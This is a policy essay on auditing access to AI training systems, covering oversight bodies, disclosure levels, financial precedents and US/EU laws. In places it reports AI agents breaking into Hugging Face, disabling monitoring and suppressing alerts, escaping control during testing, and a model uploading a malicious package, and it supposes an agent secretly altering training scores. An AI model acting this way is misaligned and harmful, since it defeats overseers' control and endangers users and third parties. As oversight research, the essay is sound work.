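| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Notice of certain major decisions; little else is public | Nothing directly, but it can replace directors | Stockholders, if a large enough majority agrees to change the trust |
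| Independent private body | Its own board | Whatever its agreement with the company allows | Nothing, but it can publish | The company, by ending its access |
| Executive agency | The administration | Models and safeguards before release, where companies have agreed | Little by itself, but the rest of the executive can restrict a model | The administration |
| Congressional team | Congress | Models used in government; training records only if the law says so | Nothing, but Congress can hold hearings or legislate | Congress |

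The most powerful watchdogs in the table are also the closest to those they may have to investigate. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but nearly all the directors behind it also run the business. The executive branch can force a company to withdraw a model overnight, but may itself have ordered the change under investigation. METR and a congressional team would be freer to report what they found, but would have to persuade others to act.

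No single body covers every case. METR got employee-like access to Anthropic only in October. If it had had that access before June, it might have seen the Fable 5 policy in advance and could have criticized it publicly. But Anthropic can end METR's access, and a government that had secretly asked for a change could press the company to do so. A congressional team could resist that pressure better, although it would have no obvious reason to examine a policy aimed at rival AI developers.

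### Congress has interests too

The argument against executive agencies also applies to a legislature. Members of Congress might welcome a model that favours incumbents or their own party. Leaders of the party that controls Congress have little reason to embarrass a president from their own party, but if the president is from the other party, they may want the team to find bias whether or not it exists. Congress could also close the team by cutting off its funding, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment.

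Careful design can reduce these problems. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, serves a single 15-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. An AI team inside that office would have some of this protection. Congress could also let either party's leaders request a test, and require the team to finalize its test questions before it sees any answers, so that neither party can choose the result.

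A watchdog doesn't have to be neutral to be useful. CAISI has reason to check models for loyalty to a foreign state, and a Congress controlled by the opposition has reason to check them for loyalty to the president. Together they would cover more than either would alone. Neither has much reason to look for a bias that both branches like, such as flattery of elected officials in general, so private researchers are better placed to report it.

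### More overseers, more leaks

Each additional overseer increases the security risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each overseer has a 2% chance of leaking a company's secrets in a given year, and that these risks are independent. With five overseers, the chance of at least one leak that year is almost 10%.

The danger of having several overseers depends on what they hold. Like other auditors of training access, they rarely need a copy of the weights, and giving five bodies copies of everything would be reckless. It would be safer to let one outside team, such as METR at Anthropic, examine the training records. The other bodies would receive its findings and have a right to ask it questions.

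That arrangement puts a lot of trust in one team, and a company that chose the team could choose a timid one. If a congressional team had the legal right to repeat a few randomly chosen checks each year, the first team would have good reason to be thorough, and still only a few outsiders would see the sensitive records.

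## What to publish and what to keep confidential

If an auditor finds that eight engineers can edit an AI company's reward code without a second approval, the directors should hear about it that day. Deciding what to tell the public is harder. Customers who rely on the model would want to know, but so would anyone hoping to tamper with it, because stealing one of those eight logins would let them change the code without anyone else's approval.

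### Reasons to keep findings private

An audit of training access records which accounts can change data, weights and reward code, who approves the changes, and where the checks fail. In the hypothetical attack that opens Banerjee and Aarne's report, foreign operatives have to get inside the company before they can study its data filters. A detailed public audit could let them learn about the filters without getting inside.

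Removing names from a report protects people less than it seems to. If the report says that two people on the reinforcement learning team can override the approval system, an attacker can look up that team on a professional networking site and send its members fake login pages.

Some findings stay dangerous to publish longer than others. Once the company fixes a flaw in its approval system, a description of the flaw is of little use to an attacker, but a list of who holds powerful permissions is useful for as long as those people keep their jobs. Cryptographers try to build systems that stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about them except the key. A company can likewise aim for approval rules that hold even if an attacker has read them. But it can't make its employees immune to bribes and threats, so it has a good reason to keep secret who holds powerful permissions.

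Training logs also contain trade secrets, such as which data a company buys and how it scores its models' answers. The risk grows with the amount disclosed. Charnock and colleagues cite Apollo Research's view that training environments are sensitive mainly when a company shares them in bulk. A public report could probably describe one improperly approved change without revealing much, but a rival with a full list of 2,000 changes would learn a lot about how the company trains its models.

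The same logs contain people's names. An engineer who fixed a dangerous fault at night and filed the paperwork late would appear in them as someone who broke a rule. Publishing her name would punish her before anyone had established what she did.

Employees may also say less if they expect their words to be published. An engineer might tell an auditor privately that reviewers approve changes without reading them, but keep quiet if his manager could recognize him in the published report. This is a stronger reason to withhold the engineer's identity than to withhold the finding. If the auditor can confirm from the records that reviewers approve large datasets within seconds, she can publish that without mentioning the engineer.

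Companies also worry that a published finding could help a customer sue them, so their lawyers might advise against commissioning an audit at all. That would be a loss, but the public has much less interest in protecting a company from liability than in keeping its reward code confidential. A customer harmed by a tampered model has a fair claim to the evidence.

### Reasons to publish

If nobody publishes anything about how an audit worked, outsiders can't tell whether it was thorough or superficial. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's controls have a serious gap. If there is one, a thorough audit would find it 80% of the time and a superficial audit 10% of the time, and neither raises false alarms. The company announces that an audit found no serious gap.

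If the customer knows the audit was strong, her estimate should fall from 30% to about 8%. If she knows it was weak, it should fall only to 28%. If she can't tell which it was and thinks both equally likely, it should fall to 19%. A company would then get the same credit for a weak audit as for a strong one, so over time companies would have little reason to pay for the better audit.

Secrecy also lets a company leave faults in place. For example, requiring a second approval for every change to reward code slows research, so a manager under pressure can delay introducing the rule for months if only a few colleagues know it is missing.

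Other companies can learn from published failures too. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that the company's filters against help with biological weapons had not worked on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 contractors exchanged about 133 million messages with its models. The Next Web explains that a flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company had no record that would have revealed the gap. Anthropic had one of its models reread the traffic and found no clearly concerning misuse. It said it was disclosing such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps.

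The gap had been closed for about four months when Anthropic published, so the disclosure gave attackers little they could use. Readers learned that Anthropic had withdrawn its February report's rating of the risk as very low, because that report had overlooked the platforms entirely. Anthropic also said the discovery made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely.

### How much to disclose

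Charnock and colleagues compare four levels of public disclosure, from nothing to a detailed report. If the company publishes nothing, the audit may still lead to repairs, but outsiders can't press for them.

A bare statement that an audit took place can do harm, because readers may take it for a clean result. Such a statement is more useful if the company has to make it before anyone knows the findings. A company with a good report has a strong reason to publish it, so if no report appears in the months after an announced audit, readers can suspect that the findings were bad. Charnock and colleagues describe an exit clause that would have roughly this effect, because it would let the company block publication of the findings but still require it to disclose the purpose and dates of the work. Silence is weak evidence of bad findings, though, if the company has another believable reason for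 it.

A summary covers the scope, the main findings, the auditor's access, the limits of the work and the recommendations. Somebody has to decide what is important enough to include, and Charnock and colleagues expect pressure to leave out near misses on the grounds that they caused no harm. In an audit of training access, a near miss may be the most informative finding. For example, customers should care if an intruder nearly replaced approved training data.

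A detailed report adds the methods, evidence and unanswered questions, so readers can judge whether the conclusions follow. It takes the longest to prepare and is the most useful to attackers and rivals.

Three variations change when the details are released or who sees them. The company can publish the details after a delay, as security researchers often do with software flaws. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public. The auditor can give the full report only to a regulator, or keep her criticisms private on condition that the company fixes the faults by a deadline.

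| What comes out | What the public can infer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, not even that an audit took place | The company faces no outside pressure |
| A statement that an audit took place | Who looked, and when | Readers may mistake it for a clean result |
| A summary | What the auditor examined, roughly what she found, and how far her access went | Readers have to trust her choice of findings |
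| A detailed report | Whether the evidence supports the conclusions | Attackers and rivals can read it too |
| A detailed report after a delay | The same, but about the past | Customers rely on the model meanwhile without knowing of its faults |
| A full report to a regulator only | That an official knows about any faults the auditor found | The official may not act |
| Criticisms published only if the company does not fix the faults | After the deadline, that there were no such criticisms or that someone accepted the repairs | Everything depends on who decides what counts as fixed |

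These options combine well. For example, an auditor could publish a summary now, give a regulator everything, and release more later if the company misses its deadline. Accountants, bank supervisors, prosecutors and privacy regulators have already tried several of these options.

### US audit firms: a year to fix it

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of US-listed companies, publishes the mistakes it finds in particular audits without naming the clients. It initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality-control system private. They stay private permanently if the firm addresses them to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the inspection report, under section 104(g)(2) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

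The rule gives firms a strong reason to fix problems, but the public can wait far longer than a year to learn about them. The board first used the rule against one of the Big Four in October 2011, when it released criticisms of Deloitte from a report dated May 2008. One was that Deloitte's culture tolerated auditors who relied largely on what their clients' managers told them. Investors who depended on Deloitte's audit opinions went more than three years without this information.

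The board also keeps secret which audits it will inspect. In 2019 KPMG paid $50 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had, among other things, altered past audit work after receiving stolen information about upcoming inspections. An auditor of training access likewise has to keep secret, from both the company and the public, which changes she plans to examine.

Twelve months is too long for AI, because a company could release several major models before the deadline. Publishing an open route into a company's training system would also endanger everyone who uses the model, whereas Deloitte was only embarrassed when its weaknesses were published. So if an AI company misses its deadline, the auditor should announce that the fix for a serious fault is overdue and what kind of harm the fault allows, without explaining how to exploit it.

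### Silicon Valley Bank: telling only the regulator

US bank examiners give a bank its ratings and warnings in confidence, and federal rules forbid the bank from publishing them. The usual reason is that news of a bad rating could start a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money and bring down a bank that might have recovered.

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after just such a run. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr, along with examination records that it would normally have kept secret. When the bank failed, it had 31 open warnings about its safety and soundness, about three times the average for comparable banks. The review concluded that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank was and had not made it fix known weaknesses quickly enough.

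Secrecy did not cause the failure, since anybody could read in the bank's accounts that its bonds had lost much of their value. But outsiders could not see the warnings accumulating, so they could not ask the Federal Reserve why it was not doing more. They learned how many warnings there had been only because the bank collapsed.

Bank ratings are kept confidential mainly because a bad one could drive away depositors and weaken the bank. That reason does not apply to an audit of training access. Customers might leave an AI company after a bad audit, but that would not make its training less secure. The company could therefore publish how many high-risk findings are open and how long each has been open. An attacker would learn almost nothing from those figures, and a supervisor would have found it hard to explain 31 open findings.

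### HSBC: a report under seal

In December 2012 HSBC agreed to pay about $1.9 billion to settle a US money-laundering case. Prosecutors deferred the criminal charges for five years while an outside monitor examined the bank's controls. In 2015 prosecutors gave the court a public summary of the monitor's first annual review and filed the full report under seal.

A customer of HSBC asked to see the monitor's report. The government and HSBC objected that criminals could use it to exploit the bank's weaknesses, and that employees would be less open with the monitor. An AI company would make the same arguments about a map of its training access. In January 2016, Judge John Gleeson ordered the release of a version with the passages most useful to criminals removed.

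An appeals court in New York reversed his order in July 2017. It held that the judge had no continuing role in supervising the agreement, so the report was not a court document that the public had a right to read. The ruling did not settle whether releasing part of the report would have helped money launderers. In a separate freedom-of-information case, an appeals court in Washington ruled in 2024 that a lower court had not properly considered whether releasing parts of the report would cause foreseeable harm, and sent the case back.

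Prosecutors let the agreement expire in December 2017 and dropped the charges. They had read the monitor's reports and could still have prosecuted the bank, so his findings put pressure on it even while they were secret. Usually no prosecutor will read an AI auditor's report, so sealing it would remove most of the pressure the auditor can apply. Gleeson's approach is more useful for AI audits than the outcome of the case. The government had asked to withhold everything, but he started from the whole report and asked which passages would help a criminal.

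### PwC and Facebook: a clean opinion

In 2011, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. Under the resulting order, Facebook had to hire an independent assessor to examine its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. It had to send the first assessment to the FTC, but kept the later ones and handed them over on request.

PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 found that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance. Facebook had learned in December 2015 that a researcher's app had passed users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The affair became a scandal in March 2018. Soon afterwards, the public could read PwC's assessment only in a heavily redacted version that the FTC had released after a privacy group requested it.

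Publishing PwC's conclusion alone would have made things worse, because users would have read that the controls worked. They needed to know how PwC had tested the controls and what Facebook had told it. The FTC's 2019 settlement, which came with a $5 billion penalty, requires assessors to gather facts, draw samples and run tests themselves, and bars them from relying primarily on what Facebook's managers assert. The FTC can also approve or remove the assessor.

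An assessor of training access who read only the approval policy could make the same mistake PwC apparently did. But a privacy programme covers an entire company, which makes "reasonable assurance" hard to define. A claim about who can edit one model's reward code is narrow enough for the auditor to state in the summary exactly what they tried and what happened.

### Redacting without misleading readers

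Readers can't tell from a redaction whether it protects a secret or hides an embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues report that Dario Amodei has proposed four grounds for redaction: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and third-party confidentiality. Under this proposal, a company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Commercial sensitivity is the loosest ground, since almost any bad news about a product can hurt sales. It would be safer to limit it to information that a rival could use to build something.

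Readers also need to know where material has been left out. METR's spring 2026 report on frontier risk left out some supporting context without marking each omission, so readers could not tell which conclusions were missing part of their evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) did better. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version of an earlier Anthropic report, and it tried to indicate wherever its conclusions drew on nonpublic evidence. When METR revised that review, it published the old and new versions together, each with an appendix on the differences.

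Someone other than the company's managers should read what the managers redact. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) showed all the redacted text to METR, to an internal review team and more broadly to its technical staff, and asked METR and the internal team whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic promised to do the same for its later report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. This check puts little burden on the company, because the reviewers have already agreed to keep its secrets, but it works only if they can publish their objections.

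A company's right to redact can matter even when it goes unused. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review for METR or removed any part of it. They say that it removed nothing, and that its feedback led to only minor changes and didn't alter their conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, but a reader who sees only published reviews can't tell how many others were vetoed. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from contracts that require assessors to get OpenAI's approval before publishing and to keep the contract terms confidential. OpenAI chose to reveal these terms, and assessors should always be free to reveal them too.

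### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic had an instance of its model Claude Mythos 5 check a report for problems, including excessive redaction. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, then asked whether the report's draft section on the risk from misaligned models misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. Claude took 24 minutes, and Anthropic printed its review in the report.

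Claude first noted that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models. It found the section largely faithful to what Anthropic believed internally. According to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026), it found no claim it thought the authors knew was false.

Claude objected, however, that Anthropic had redacted one incident in full. Claude considered it among the most informative incidents of the period about whether the models were aligned. The Next Web quotes Claude as saying that "the public record is poorer for its absence". Claude argued that Anthropic could have published a more general version without the sensitive details.

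Anthropic called the criticisms fair. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time. The second, in Clubic's numbering, was about the redacted incident, which stayed redacted. Clubic also reports that Anthropic added some caveats to the section after reading the review, and that it thought a third criticism, about why the risk rating had risen, went slightly too far.

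thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, places the gap in an appendix, in the part on how Anthropic tests its monitoring of AI agents. The newsletter welcomed the report as a whole, because Anthropic had revealed several embarrassing failures that it did not have to disclose. But Anthropic described those failures as only a "representative sample", and thezvi worried that the missing incident might be worse than the published ones.

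There is some evidence that Anthropic does not redact merely to avoid embarrassment. After Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository during a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. That makes a security or confidentiality reason for the redaction more plausible, though it does not explain why Anthropic could not publish even an abstract. If the hidden incident had involved training access, an abstract might have read: "An AI agent changed how a training run scored its answers. Automated monitoring did not flag the change. An engineer noticed it after two days." Readers would learn how the control failed without an attacker learning which run or monitor was involved.

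Claude's review is weak evidence that the rest of the section was sound. Anthropic trained Claude, chose what it could see and wrote its instructions, and a model with a hidden loyalty could have praised the section just as easily. Claude's criticism is more credible than its praise because it went against the company that made it. Publishing the criticism also let readers know that the missing material was important, which the redaction alone would not have shown. An outside reviewer who had read the unredacted account of the incident could say whether Claude was right about the abstract. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an external review of the report but had not done so when the report was published.

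### A sample public summary

The invented audit of Model M, whose opinion appeared earlier, could lead to a public summary like this one:

> An outside auditor tested the company's claim that, from 1 March to 30 September 2026, nobody could change the post-training data or reward code of Model M without a second authorized person's approval. She did not examine pretraining, and she relied on the company's list of its training systems. She matched about 2,000 logged changes to their approvals, chose which staff to interview, and attempted prohibited changes in a copy of the training system. She has moderate confidence that the claim is true, except that for part of the period fewer than ten staff could approve their own requests. The company has removed that permission, and she found no logged use of it. One other high-risk fault has been open for 40 days, and the board has a full description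 of it. If the auditor has not confirmed a repair within another 50 days, she will publish the kind of harm the fault allows. The company paid for the audit and refused no request for access. It removed two details from this summary for security reasons, and the auditor says neither affects her conclusions.

The confidential opinion said that three administrators could approve their own requests until 9 June. The public version says "fewer than ten staff", because a colleague or an attacker could easily work out who the three administrators were. It also leaves out the number of systems, the team and the date, none of which would help a customer decide how far to trust the model.

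The summary gives the scope beside every count because a count means little until readers know where the company looked. After Anthropic reported that its models had breached real organizations during evaluations, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress from Texas, complained that the company had not fully answered several questions. These included which period, models and types of evaluation its review of 141,006 runs covered, and whether it could now affirm that the three incidents it had disclosed were the only ones.

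A company would most want to delete the sentence about the open fault. A competent attacker will already assume that a weakness exists but won't know where it is, and the summary doesn't reveal its location. Customers, who may have assumed there was no such weakness, learn that there is one and when to expect it to be fixed.

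## What laws and signed commitments require

No law yet requires the company behind Model M to commission the audit in that summary. Illinois will come closest, requiring large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. California and the European Union already require developers to explain how they manage severe risks, and New York will from 2027. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Lawmakers mostly had dangerous AI abilities in mind, such as help with biological weapons, so these rules only partly cover changes to training.

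| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 |
| Main companies covered | Revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The same | Similar thresholds | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
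| What they examine | Catastrophic risks; an outside auditor checks compliance and internal controls | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Systemic risks; outside evaluators also test models under the Code of Practice |
| Who receives the results | The state's emergency agency and attorney general | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
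| What the public sees | Safety framework, model reports, redacted audit report | Safety framework, model reports | Safety framework, model reports | Summaries, where needed to manage the risks |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

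### The Illinois audit

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It requires each large developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Under the act, a catastrophe is a single incident in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

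The outside auditor checks whether the company met these duties and assesses its internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. She can see unredacted documents and anything else she reasonably needs, though the company may make her read them on site and restrict her notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and her fee cannot depend on the result.

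One provision that bears directly on training access requires the company to explain in its framework how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Like Anthropic's definition of a critical safety incident, this wording clearly covers swapped weights but less clearly covers poisoned training data. It does not cover edits to a system prompt. A change that the chief executive orders may well count as authorized.

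Because the Act focuses on catastrophe, it probably also would not cover a model that steered nurses towards one manufacturer's drugs or one that slanted policy memos. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", so the Act would offer little protection against a change that the government had lawfully requested.

A company can have more of its training audited by writing it into its framework, because the Act fines companies that break their own frameworks. The auditor has to check a promise that two people approve every change to reward code, but has little to check if the framework promises only "appropriate controls". Vague promises also leave little to be fined for, which gives company lawyers a reason to prefer them.

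The state may also learn less than the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a redacted version and send officials a copy of it. Officials can ask for access to the report itself, but the Act allows redactions there too. The company can redact material on grounds that include trade secrets and cybersecurity, and must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the auditor found that eight engineers could each edit reward code on their own, the company could plausibly redact that finding on security grounds.

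Companies have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but an unauthorized modification of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A company that found a backdoor before it hurt anyone would often not have to report it. The main exception is when the model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

### Self-reporting in California and New York

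Illinois took most of its wording from SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). California's law has the same provision on protecting weights but doesn't require an outside audit, so a company can describe strong controls in its framework without anyone independent testing them. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to address opponents' concerns. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat.

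New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has followed the same template since it was amended, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). It gives companies 72 hours to report incidents. It does not require an audit either, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026).

California has since passed two laws about AI auditors, both signed on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state must certify independent verification organizations to assess AI systems by 1 January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. An executive order later that month set earlier deadlines for some of this work, requiring the state to publish its criteria for verification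 organizations by 1 May 2027 and complete key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, so neither produces a report on a company that doesn't want one. They could still matter for training access. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 defined an audit as a check against state law or an "advanced safety standard". If there were such a standard for approving changes to training data, a certified organization could test a company against it.

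### The European Union's wider powers

The EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattack. Companies can show they comply by following a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused in 2025 and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but the Act still binds both.

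Under the Code, a signatory must make someone responsible for assuring the board, or another suitably independent body, that its risk management works. Independent outside evaluators must also test its models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. The Code covers security against insiders as well as outside attackers. But the evaluators examine what a model can do and tends to do, so they could finish without learning who can edit its reward code.

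Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and require access to it, including its source code. To use these powers to find out who can change a model's training, the Commission would have to connect its questions to a duty in the AI Act. The duty to protect the model's cybersecurity seems the most suitable. The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million, a much stronger deterrent than the American fines.

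### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, three mechanisms that researchers also recommend. The term "internal controls" is broad enough that a company could read it as either including or excluding permissions to change training.

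The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Because the president would choose that person, they would be badly placed to investigate a change made for the president's benefit.

A voluntary promise can still create legal risk. If a company tells the public that it has controls it lacks, a state can sue it for deception. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on this kind of argument.

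### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office alleges that OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so "without proper oversight". Bonta blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

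Two of the allegations concern controls that an audit of training access would examine. The complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents working inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, as reported in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also alleges that agents obtained administrator-level access to critical systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. An agent with that access might be able to give itself permission to change training data and then hide the change. The reported allegations do not include a case of an agent doing this.

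The complaint says OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these cases are self-reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports on the attack, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. No court has ruled on the claims.

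California wants civil penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court treated 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe only $200,000, though courts can count violations in other ways. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order changing how the company works. Such an order could matter most for training access if it required specific controls and an outsider to check them, as the Federal Trade Commission's order did for Facebook's privacy programme.

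### Employees who report concerns

Much of what Bonta alleges came from OpenAI's own disclosures. When a company does not disclose a problem, officials may depend on an employee to report it, and the law protects some employees better than others.

Illinois and California give special protections to "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the AI safety law. An engineer who sees a colleague falsify an approval for the nurses' data might meet neither condition, and would then have to rely on general whistleblower law, which Illinois leaves in place.

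Protection also depends on whom she tells. Illinois protects disclosures to the state agency, the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. California's list is similar. Neither list includes an embedded evaluator from METR. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. Even if that was the reason, these provisions would not obviously have protected him.

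Large developers in Illinois must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company and must update them every month. Officers and directors receive the reports each quarter, but the company need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. This exception helps an employee who suspects the chief executive, provided the staff handling the report do not tell the chief executive about it.

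The EU's whistleblower rules, which the AI Act applies to breaches of the Act, protect more people, including contractors and former workers. Contractors who work on post-training data may be the first to notice suspicious instructions.

### What California's experts recommended

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom asked for advice on whether AI companies should have to host verification organizations on site, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*. The resulting 85-page report came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it in consultation with outside experts Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich.

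*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the official summary, recommends that the state set baseline standards and require independent verification during training, development and deployment. It does not specify whether verifiers should work on site. A verifier working during training, on site or remotely, could check changes as staff made them, but only if the standards required a review of approvals and permissions as well as test results.

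UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that verification organizations would need a licence and would give regulators their unredacted findings. That would correct one of the Illinois law's main weaknesses. The state could also order an immediate shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The developer could challenge the order in court but would have to obey it in the meantime.

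CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes a report suggesting that officials consider assigning auditors to companies, and that the state be able to revoke the licences of auditors who lack independence or expertise. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The report also recommends shortening the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, and protecting contractors and former employees who speak up.

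None of this has legal force unless California's legislature acts. Legislators can start introducing bills on 7 December. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, but he did not mention audits in the statement CalMatters quotes.

### Should the law require audits?

Without a legal requirement, companies decide what an auditor examines and can stop rehiring an auditor after a bad report. One company may commission a thorough audit while another commissions a short review of its policies. A law can set the same minimum for both and penalize a company that refuses. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as part of a wider shift away from relying on companies' self-reporting.

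Opponents object to the cost. The Next Web notes that OpenAI gave the researchers roughly $400,000 in computing credits for the Hugging Face investigation, and that they used a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. A law that requires audits without saying who pays for the computing power could therefore make auditors more dependent on the companies they examine.

Brundage and colleagues put the minimum cost of an AAL-2 audit at $1 million, a modest 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company covered by the Illinois law. But Illinois can fine a company at most $1 million for its first failure to hire an auditor, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to comply that year.

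The lack of standards is a stronger objection. Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI, unlike accounting, has no such standards. Auditors may need to do audits to work out good standards, though, and Levi and colleagues suggest that companies consider a trial audit before audits become compulsory.

Companies and auditors might also learn to satisfy the law on paper while changing little. California's report aims to prevent such "regulatory theater", in the words of Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). The risk is greatest when a law requires only that a company have a policy, or lets the company write the policy it will be judged against.

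State laws also differ from one another, and the Trump administration strongly opposes them. A single federal standard would be simpler for companies to follow. Illinois would accept compliance with a designated federal standard in place of its own rules, but only if that standard required audits roughly as strict as its own, or stricter.

The case for legally requiring an audit is stronger for a narrow audit of training access than for a general audit of AI safety. A law could require a second person to approve every change to training data, reward code and weights, and require the auditor to try to make a change without that approval. The company would pass only if its system blocked the attempt, so showing the auditor a policy would not be enough.
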